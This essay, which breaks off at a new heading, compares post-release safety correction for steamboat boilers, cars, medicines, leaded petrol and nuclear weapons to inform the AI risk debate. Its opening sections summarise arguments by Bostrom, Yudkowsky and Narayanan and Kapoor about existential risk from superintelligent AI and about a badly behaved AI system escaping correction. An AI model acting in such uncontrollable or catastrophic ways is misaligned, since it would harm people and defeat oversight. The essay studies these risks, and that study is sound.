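# Making a technology safe after its release: nuclear weapons, the internet and the argument over AI

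## What it means to make a technology safe after release

Iterative harm reduction is the practice of making a technology safer by repeatedly correcting the harms that people observe while using it. For example, a company sells a product, the product injures some of its buyers, somebody works out why, and the next version lacks the fault. The practice suits ordinary technologies, meaning those whose failures are limited enough for society to survive them and learn. It is much less clear whether it also suits collective dangers, which are risks that fall on a whole society, or on humanity, including people who never chose to take them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this dispute urgent, and both sides argue from older technologies, above all nuclear weapons and the internet.

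One camp favors precaution, which means restricting an activity because of the harm one expects from it, before anyone has demonstrated that harm. The other favors resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover.

### The case against waiting for errors, and the case for it

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person fares). Car theft is personal and endurable, the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal, Bostrom's word for outcomes that destroy the victims or cripple them for good. He calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. The distinction between scope and intensity matters here because a danger can threaten everyone and still leave them able to repair the damage. A failure is unrecoverable when it is so large or so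 permanent that nobody can apply its lesson afterwards.

The philosopher Bostrom thought trial and error "unworkable" for such failures. He called for foresight and for preventive action, with people accepting the moral and economic sacrifices in advance. He expected this to be difficult. Nobody has lived through such a disaster, so public fear is probably badly calibrated. Reducing the risk also benefits everyone on Earth, so there is little market incentive to pay for it.

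In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that engineers learn from small failures, but argues that a project can include any number of survivable trials and still allow only one attempt overall. A country at war, for example, can learn from some of its many skirmishes and still fall permanently. He thinks the problem is worse for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Any experiment that researchers are sure to survive must use a system too weak to kill them, so it differs in the most important respect from the systems they are worried about.

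The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as "normal technology", a tool that spreads gradually and that people can keep under control. They argue that nobody can know AI's risks well enough before deployment to target precautions correctly, and that restriction brings dangers of its own. If policy confines powerful models to a few firms, thousands of applications come to depend on the same few models, and one flaw or theft can defeat the whole arrangement. Measures such as early-warning systems, hardened software and mandatory incident reporting take effort before any harm occurs, but they help against dangers that nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a badly behaved system to fail in unimportant work long before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

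On at least one point, these positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability* on the forum LessWrong, readers collected earlier replies to him. Among them were Paul Christiano's view that researchers will learn a lot about alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) from experiments, and Joe Carlsmith's that people still learn from failures short of extinction. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the issue was whether people learn enough from such failures, not whether they learn anything. Another reader described this as a control problem, in which disaster follows when a system drifts off course faster than somebody corrects it. That seems the most helpful way to put it, since it applies to household appliances as well as to superintelligence, and since we can examine each part of the correction process.

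### From release to an adopted remedy

A correction has six steps: release, harm, detection, attribution, remedy, and adoption of the remedy. Each step has its own requirements, and if one fails, the later ones do not happen.

Release puts a product into conditions that its designers did not think to test. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it missed two thirds of cases and gave physicians too many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation the tool relied on a judgement that physicians would not yet have made when they used it in practice. Failures like this are the best argument for learning from use. But developers can learn this way with little harm only while few people depend on the product and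 somebody can still withdraw it.

For a technology to be made safe after release, the harm it does must be small enough to survive and frequent enough to study, and must leave people able to correct the fault. In 1982, as Yudkowsky recounts, ground controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a repair. Whether a failure is unrecoverable depends on who suffers it, since the lander was lost but NASA still had its engineers and could build other probes.

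The main obstacle to detecting harm is delay. Feedback delay, the time between the start of a harm and an effective correction, can last decades for slow diseases. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, observes that markets supply safety well when a failure harms customers immediately and they can see what happened, as with an air crash. Markets do badly when the harm is hard to recognize for years, as with asbestos or cigarettes, or when it falls on other people, as with pollution.

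Attribution means establishing which product, actor or design caused a harm. This is fairly straightforward after a transport accident, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. It is extremely hard with social media. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the research on its harms as still inconclusive and contested, and give this as one reason regulators moved slowly. Even a celebrated success can be explained wrongly, but a rough attribution is sometimes good enough. Nielsen's essay at first repeated the well-known story that square windows brought down the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, until a reader told him that the story rests on a misreading of the accident report. The manufacturer had strengthened the cabin and its openings anyway, and the accident rate fell.

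The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that an unfamiliar mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than an unfamiliar technology does. A new kind of factory that emits a known pollutant poses a known problem. But when scientists discover that a widely used substance does damage in an unsuspected way, the finding meets both honest scientific doubt and self-interested denial, which outsiders struggle to tell apart.

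Fixing a technology after release requires knowing what to change and having the power to change it. Parson divides that power into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. People tend to lack the knowledge early in a technology's life and the power later, once they have built businesses on it. This problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma.

Last, people have to adopt the remedy. Old products stay in use, owners ignore recalls, and a developer cannot take back copies of an AI model it has published for anyone to download. Users also adjust their behaviour. When cars burn less fuel per mile, people drive more, and Parson cites an estimate that this can undo up to a third of the saving.

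### What a delay costs

Suppose a new product causes 10 harms a month when it first goes on sale, and its use and the harms both double every six months. If a correction takes full effect after 6 months, the product will have caused about 87 harms by then. If the correction takes six times as long, 36 months, the total will be about 5,450, or 63 times as many.

The formula is

H = h(e^(gT) − 1)/g

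where H is the total number of harms before the correction, h is the monthly rate of harm at the start, g is the continuous monthly growth rate, T is the feedback delay in months, and e is the constant 2.718. For a quantity that doubles every six months, g is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 6, or about 0.1155. The formula adds up a monthly rate that begins at h and has grown to h·e^(gt) after t months. If use does not grow at all, the sum is just h multiplied by T.

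| Feedback delay | Harms if use is constant | Harms if use doubles every 12 months | Harms if use doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 72 | 87 |
| 12 months | 120 | 173 | 260 |
| 24 months | 240 | 519 | 1,298 |
| 36 months | 360 | 1,212 | 5,453 |

The product's growth rate matters about as much as the delay. With the same three-year delay, lengthening the product's doubling time from six months to twelve prevents more than three quarters of the harm. A regulator who cannot speed up the science may still be able to reduce the harm by slowing sales.

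The figures also understate the harm, because they are based on the assumption that it stops as soon as the technology is corrected. Suppose instead that every new unit is safe from month 36, but the old ones leave service gradually, half of those remaining each year. There are 640 harms a month when the remedy appears, and the old units cause roughly 11,080 more after that, twice as many as came before.

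This analysis covers harms that occur one after another, and applies very little to a small chance of an unrecoverable failure. If the harms are deaths, the three-year delay almost certainly causes about 5,450 of them. A second technology that hurts nobody in normal use, but has a one in 1.5 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, has nearly the same average toll, about 5,300. The first technology produces evidence every few days from the beginning, rising to some twenty deaths a day by the end, and somebody could investigate each one. The second produces no evidence before the failure, and nobody would be left to investigate afterwards. H counts the harms before a correction, so it can't measure a failure that nobody survives to correct.

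A long record without an unrecoverable failure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of such a failure each year, the chance of thirty years without one is about 74 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 97 per cent. Thirty years without a failure are likely in either case, so they provide little evidence about which risk is the true one.

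*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Progress Forum, points out that a slight risk of catastrophe can outweigh the benefits of a technology that is otherwise very good for human welfare. Including that risk in a calculation requires an estimate of its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no class of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and that forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If the one in 1.5 million above is wrong by up to a factor of a hundred in either direction, the average toll could be anywhere from 53 to 530,000. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such numbers cannot justify restrictions. Bostrom accepts that the estimates are subjective but holds that people must act on the best ones they have.

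A commenter in the *Irretrievability* discussion pointed out that surviving one dangerous attempt is not enough if others follow. The risk on the nth attempt must shrink faster than in proportion to 1/n, or failure eventually becomes certain. This is correct, but "eventually" can be a very long time. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years without failure is about one in 23,000. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the chance of failure over the same period is only about 7 per cent. Steady improvement therefore helps a great deal even against the worst outcomes, provided that people can find out what to improve without suffering one.

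### Three claims about a safety record

People who cite the history of a technology often slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

One meaning is that the technology became safer over time. This is a claim about rates, and good statistics can settle it. For instance, airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, according to Nielsen. But total harm can rise even as the rate falls. If each use becomes half as dangerous while use grows tenfold, five times as many people get hurt.

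Another claim is that the harm suffered on the way was acceptable. No trend in the figures can establish that, because it depends on what people gained, who was hurt and whether they had any say. Parson notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. The people who enjoyed the product may not be the ones counted in the 5,450. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a similar objection to the other camp, arguing that Bostrom's grid relegates planet-wide mass suffering to a lesser category so long as humanity survives it. Bostrom did say that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but the objection still applies to anyone, on either side, who treats eventual recovery as cancelling the losses.

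The remaining claim, that the worst outcome was never likely, is the hardest to support because the evidence is that something did not happen. Parson counts civil nuclear power among the successes of risk management, but warns that a low death toll does not prove that anyone is managing a rare and severe risk well. He adds that letting damage grow and then catching up works only where nature can absorb the damage without collapsing suddenly. The sociologist Steve Fuller is more confident. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that humanity is not powerful enough to build a weapon that would annihilate it, but is strong enough to recover from its errors of design or judgement. Every recovery so far is consistent with his view, but equally consistent with luck, because if humanity had failed to recover, no one would be left to examine the record.

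### Why the bomb and the internet

Nuclear weapons became a standard comparison for AI because they are the clearest example of a technology that nobody wants to make safe by learning from its worst failure. In a commentary carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark said that people invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire and the seat belt after accidents with cars, but that learning from mistakes is an "awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI. Nuclear weapons also offer a precedent for nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability.

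The other camp prefers the internet as an analogy. Like AI, it is a general-purpose digital technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor group it with electricity as a technology that transformed society but was still "normal", with effects that unfolded over decades while people adapted. The example is somewhat awkward for them, given what they say about tracing the harms of social media. Military uses aside, they consider nuclear weapons the wrong analogy for AI accidents and prefer nuclear power, where the consequences of poor safety fell mostly on the country that tolerated it and no arms race followed.

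## Boilers, cars, medicines and leaded petrol: the record of ordinary technologies

Most of the evidence that iterative harm reduction works comes from technologies less dramatic than nuclear weapons and older than the internet. Steamboat boilers, cars, medicines and leaded petrol all killed or injured many people, and people eventually made each of them safer or stopped using it. That took from a few months to most of a century.

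### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat boilers on the Mississippi and its tributaries mostly exploded at or near the dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why. Captains kept the fires burning during a stop to avoid having to raise steam again, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire heated bare metal and weakened it. Rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why.

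In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, probably the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. Among other things, they disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. But the separate edition of their report ran to only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of long extracts. Good evidence about the causes of explosions had existed for over a decade before it reached many of the people who ran boilers.

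The law was also slow to respond. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes these laws as virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. At the federal level, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), steamboat owners resisted regulation, experts disagreed about what caused the explosions, and many members of Congress doubted they had the constitutional power to interfere.

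In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. By July the U.S. Congress had passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation. The Act failed mainly because of how it set up inspection. Judges appointed the inspectors, but boat owners called them in and paid them five dollars a visit, their only income from the job. Inspectors had to give an opinion on whether the boiler was sound, but the Act named no test, and looking at a boiler reveals little about how much pressure it can take. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which lowered the pressure but put no water back. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

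Engineers already had a better test, the hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits without a violent explosion. In 1843 the U.S. Congress was still asking examiners whether this was the best method. In August 1852 it required the test every year for passenger steamers, generally at one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers. The new inspectors needed the Treasury Secretary's approval and no longer depended on owners for their fees. They licensed engineers and pilots, and had to check that the boilers received enough water even when the boat was standing still. The Act exempted ferries, tugs and all steamers under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*.

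The table below covers the western rivers in the five years before and after each Act, with the late 1820s for comparison. A person-mile is one person carried one mile. The counts are Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates multiplied by their traffic estimates.

| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
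| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1833–37 | 1,987 | 45 | 437 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 3,882 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–52 | 8,493 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 12,480 | 29 | 232 | 2 | 19 |

The death rate fell by more than 60 per cent after the 1838 Act, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of that Act once they allowed for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They did find a large effect of the 1852 Act. That effect disappeared when they moved the Act's start back to 1850 or 1848 in their model, as it should if the Act was the cause. The result is still not conclusive, because they had only 36 yearly figures, and better water gauges and independently driven pumps were spreading at about the same time. The improvement also faded somewhat, with 346 deaths from 1858 to 1860.

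Boilers on land went through the same process half a century later. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. Insurers' own inspections helped, but no state had a legal boiler code until Massachusetts wrote one after a shoe factory in Brockton blew up in 1905, killing 58 people. Despite objections from some boiler makers and railway managers, ASME followed with a national code, whose first edition is dated 1914. Although a private society wrote this code, ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states have since adopted parts of it by law.

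### Cars

American road deaths per mile have fallen by about 95 per cent in a century. The figures below show deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. They come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026), except for the last row, which is a projection from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety. Developers of self-driving cars also measure safety by the mile.

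| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

For decades, officials and manufacturers mostly blamed crashes on drivers. They were often right, but this drew attention away from why people died in crashes they might have survived. Doctors and engineers studying injuries pointed to a second collision, in which the driver hits the steering column or a passenger goes through the windscreen. A better car could make that collision less deadly, whoever caused the crash. In 1965, after the road death rate had been rising for several years, Ralph Nader brought this argument to a large audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

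The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of September 1966 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards applied to cars built from 1968 and covered seat belts, steering columns that collapse on impact, and other features. But in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts in 1984, about sixteen years after the first standards took effect. About nine in ten people in front seats now wear them.

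It is hard to tell from the death rate alone how much of the improvement came from the 1966 Act. The rate fell by an average of 3.9 per cent a year between 1921 and 1961, before any federal standards for car design, and by about 2.7 per cent a year between 1966 and 2025. Better roads, faster ambulances, and changes in who drives and where also affect the rate.

NHTSA has therefore estimated the benefit feature by feature. For seat belts, its analysts compare how often belted and unbelted people die in similar crashes, then calculate how many more would have died without belts. In a 2015 study they estimated that safety features saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. This total includes features that manufacturers introduced before any standard required them, so it does not measure the effect of the Act alone. The economist Sam Peltzman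 argued in 1975 that the standards saved no lives on balance, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and hit more pedestrians. Later research has generally found this effect to be much smaller.

Many people still died on the roads while cars were becoming safer. Federal Highway Administration figures add up to about 4.05 million American road deaths from 1900 to 2024. About 2.5 million of these came after 1966, mostly because Americans drove more. The worst year was 1972, with 55,600 deaths. At the 1966 death rate per mile, driving in 2024 would have killed about 181,000 people, more than four times as many as actually died. Iterative harm reduction therefore prevented a very large number of deaths, but the remaining deaths still outnumbered those in most wars.

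### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors were already giving successfully as tablets and powder. Its chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous, and American law did not require it to. It began shipping the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide in September, and doctors reported the first deaths in October. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

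The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its inspectors to trace the bottles, and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. The deaths came from the few gallons that people had already drunk. The FDA could seize the drug only because its label was false, since an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If the company had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal power to seize it.

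Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, nine months after the first shipments. A manufacturer now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and could sell it if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. Lawmakers concluded from the poisonings that the fault lay in selling untested drugs, so they required precaution with every new drug instead of only banning diethylene glycol in medicines.

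The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly appointed reviewer at the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, particularly after she read reports of nerve damage in patients. She did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the births of many babies with severely shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it.

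About 10,000 children affected by thalidomide were born worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the American company had given the drug to more than a thousand doctors for supposed trials. The comparison resembles an experiment with and without precaution. Tracing the harm to the drug also depended partly on luck, because limb defects of this kind were so rare that a few dozen cases in one region stood out. If thalidomide had caused the same number of heart defects, which are common, doctors might well have taken much longer to notice.

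In October 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove, using controlled studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA had actively approved it. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to reform the drug industry, and the scandal won him enough votes to pass the law. The FDA then had older medicines reviewed by the new standard and found that about 1,000 of some 3,400 products did not work for any of their claimed uses.

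This protection can also keep useful drugs from patients. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other economists replied that the number was already falling before 1962. Patients who die waiting for a useful drug are harder to count than those killed by a bad one. Regulators also still need to learn from a drug's use after approval, because trials can miss rare reactions. If each person's risk of a reaction is p, the chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people suffers it is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 1,000. A trial with no such reactions therefore gives good evidence only against risks larger than that. A risk of 1 in 2,000 would go unseen in more than a fifth of trials this size, yet would harm about 5,000 people if ten million took the drug. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after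 approval, and sometimes withdraw a drug. Medicine today combines precaution before sale with correction afterwards, which is one reason people who want licensing for AI often cite it.

Diethylene glycol poisonings happened again in other countries. In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died of kidney failure after taking cough and cold syrups contaminated with it and a related chemical. A way to prevent such deaths had existed for 84 years, but it depended on somebody testing the syrup.

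### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is the least reassuring of the four cases, because experts predicted the harm. In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early and wastes power. Sales began in 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant making the additive died after suffering hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill.

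The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the danger to the public was slow poisoning from exhaust, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before people noticed. A committee of experts then compared about 250 men with different degrees of exposure, including drivers and garage workers. The committee had only a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure and heavier traffic might change the result, and urged further research at public expense. Sales resumed in 1926, but the government did not fund the research.

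For the next four decades, much of the research on the health effects of leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. Kehoe held that the body naturally takes in lead and gets rid of it, and that anyone who wanted restrictions should first demonstrate harm. This was hard to do because almost everyone had soon breathed and swallowed lead, which made a typical level in the blood look normal and left almost nobody unexposed for comparison. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had come across the problem while trying to measure the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

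The warnings of the 1920s failed because lead harmed factory workers and the wider public in such different ways. The factory deaths were sudden and had an obvious cause, and companies responded with better ventilation and closed equipment. The wider harm was a small loss of intelligence in very many children and some additional heart disease in adults. No doctor could tell that petrol was the reason a child was doing slightly worse at school. Detection and attribution both failed, and the people who could have fixed them had little reason to try.

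The first big change came partly by accident. To meet the exhaust limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970, American manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from 1975. Lead ruins these converters, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel regardless of any concern about children's health. Around the same time, the Environmental Protection Agency began to limit lead on health grounds. A national survey then found that average levels of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the use of leaded petrol. This was much more than officials had expected, and it helped persuade the agency to cut the permitted amount by about 90 per cent from 1986. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar pattern in pollution policy generally, where advocates of control tend to lose the first one or two disputes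 and win later, once the harm has grown and somebody has shown that an alternative works.

The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021. That was 98 years after the first sale. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Average blood lead in the United States has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s, though removing lead from paint, pipes and food cans also contributed.

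### Whether markets alone would have been enough

People could correct these technologies because each failure was limited in scale or speed. An exploding boiler or a poisonous batch of medicine usually killed a few hundred people at most. The explosions on the steamship *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,500, according to ASME, but the rest of the country could still respond. Leaded petrol reached almost the whole population, but it did its damage slowly enough for people to stop it. Correction also required visible victims and an identifiable cause. Boiler explosions, car crashes and poisonous medicines produced both fairly quickly. Leaded petrol produced neither outside the factories for fifty years, and governments did very little for most of that time.

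All four remedies eventually relied on the law, but that does not prove the law was necessary. Boilers should be the best case for leaving safety to the market, since an explosion destroyed the owner's boat, often in front of his customers. Langlois and colleagues argue that steamboats were becoming steadily safer without effective regulation, and the rate of explosions fell by nearly four fifths between the late 1820s and the years just before the 1852 Act. But most of that fall had happened by the early 1840s. Deaths per person-mile then rose by about 30 per cent in the decade before the Act, while boats were becoming larger and more crowded.

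They also projected the rate of explosions if the earlier trend had continued. The projected rate for 1860 is still higher than the actual rate in 1853, the first full year of the new law. Over eight years the difference is about 80 explosions, or roughly a thousand deaths at the average number of deaths per explosion at the time. Markets might have reached the same level of safety eventually, but many more people would have died in the meantime.

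The other cases support the claim less. Cars became much safer before 1966, but the states were building roads, licensing drivers and policing traffic throughout that time. Massengill's customers could punish the company only after its poisonous medicine had killed people. Drivers had a reason to keep buying leaded petrol, because they got a smoother engine while other people's children breathed the exhaust.

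The Act of 1838 showed that compulsion is not enough either. It made inspection mandatory before anyone had settled what inspectors should test, and left them dependent on the people they were inspecting. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the federal government may have done more for boiler safety by paying for research and spreading the results than through its rules. Even if they are right, markets alone did not make boilers safer, since no steamboat owner had paid for the research that involved blowing up boilers in a quarry.

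## Nuclear weapons from 1945: safer devices and a danger that remains

Nuclear weapons have become much less likely to explode by accident because engineers studied what had gone wrong and changed the design, much as they had with boilers. It is harder to say whether nuclear war has become less likely, because no government can risk learning about that from experience. Some of the people who built the bomb saw this at once and tried to have governments control it before an arms race began.

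### The plans of 1945 and 1946

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the American Secretary of War a memorandum now known as the Franck Report (1945). They expected secrecy to fail within a few years because physicists in other countries knew the basic science, and they doubted that anyone could corner the world's uranium. They thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. The scientists also warned that a larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

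The Franck Report suggested demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan, and then seeking international control. An international board could ration uranium ore, which would be simple but would rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium, which would take more trust. The US government ignored the report (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

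Within a year, however, international control was official American policy. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its consultants, published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report argued that there was little hope in a system where countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked on them, because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have them all if the system broke down. The plan relied partly on the mistaken belief that nuclear fuel could be "denatured" to make it useless for bombs.

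Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, added penalties for violators that no country could veto. His version also called for a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, destroying all bombs within three months, and setting up controls afterwards. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

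Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The United States was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army.

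Two further obstacles would have remained even with more good will. First, any staged plan favours one side before it is complete. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Second, inspection itself threatened the Soviet Union, because visits thorough enough to convince the Americans that it was hiding nothing would also have shown them where to drop their bombs.

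This history should trouble people who favour precaution, because foresight did not prevent an arms race. The Chicago scientists described the danger correctly and early, and the United States, then the only country with the bomb, adopted a version of their remedy. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, did not trust each other. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

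### Bombs that fell out of aircraft

The first nuclear bombs were safe because crews kept the core of uranium or plutonium apart from the explosives until they needed it. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed weapons, with the core permanently inside, so that bombers could leave at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", but experts at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, concluded in a 1959 study that absolute safety was impossible if the weapons were to be ready for use, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). They also warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

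On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains how one of them went through almost its whole firing sequence. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew were supposed to remove with a cord, which let a generator power the bomb. Pressure switches responded to the bomb's height, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, its impact switch sent the signal to fire. One more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and blocked the signal. The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its main battery never started. Its safety switch turned to "armed" on impact, but the shock also broke the switch's contacts.

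People still disagree about how narrow an escape this was. Bill Stevens, a retired Sandia engineer quoted by the Nuclear Museum, pointed out that one can say the bomb worked exactly as its designers intended, or that every safeguard but one failed. The switch's record elsewhere supports the more worrying description. Wellerstein cites a Sandia film in which engineers mention more than thirty incidents where switches of this kind operated by accident. Nobody seems to have published how often the switches worked correctly, so the figure does not give a probability of failure, but the switch was a poor safeguard to depend on alone.

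After the crash, Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up a modification that removed the cords from these bombs. But the Air Force kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, a practice called airborne alert, for seven more years, until 1968. Parker Jones, another Sandia engineer, later judged that the bomb had not been safe enough for these flights.

In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert with four hydrogen bombs aboard collided with its refuelling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives went off in two of the bombs according to the Defense Department summary in *The Broken Arrow Project*, and in three according to the National Security Archive. There was no nuclear explosion, but the blasts scattered plutonium. More than 1,600 American personnel worked on the clean-up and shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation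 to the United States, while divers and submersibles searched the Mediterranean for a missing bomb until April. Afterwards the Air Force reduced its airborne alert missions but did not end them.

Two years later another B-52 crashed on sea ice near Thule in Greenland, killing one of its crew and breaking up all four of its bombs. The Air Force had kept a bomber over Thule at all hours to watch the early-warning radar there and report if an attack destroyed it. This time the United States ended airborne alert altogether. A Department of Defense summary gives the accidents as one reason, along with the cost of the flights and the arrival of long-range missiles that could do part of the bombers' job. Senior defence officials had wanted to end the flights for several years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), but as with leaded petrol, they succeeded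 only once there was an alternative.

### How the weapons became safer

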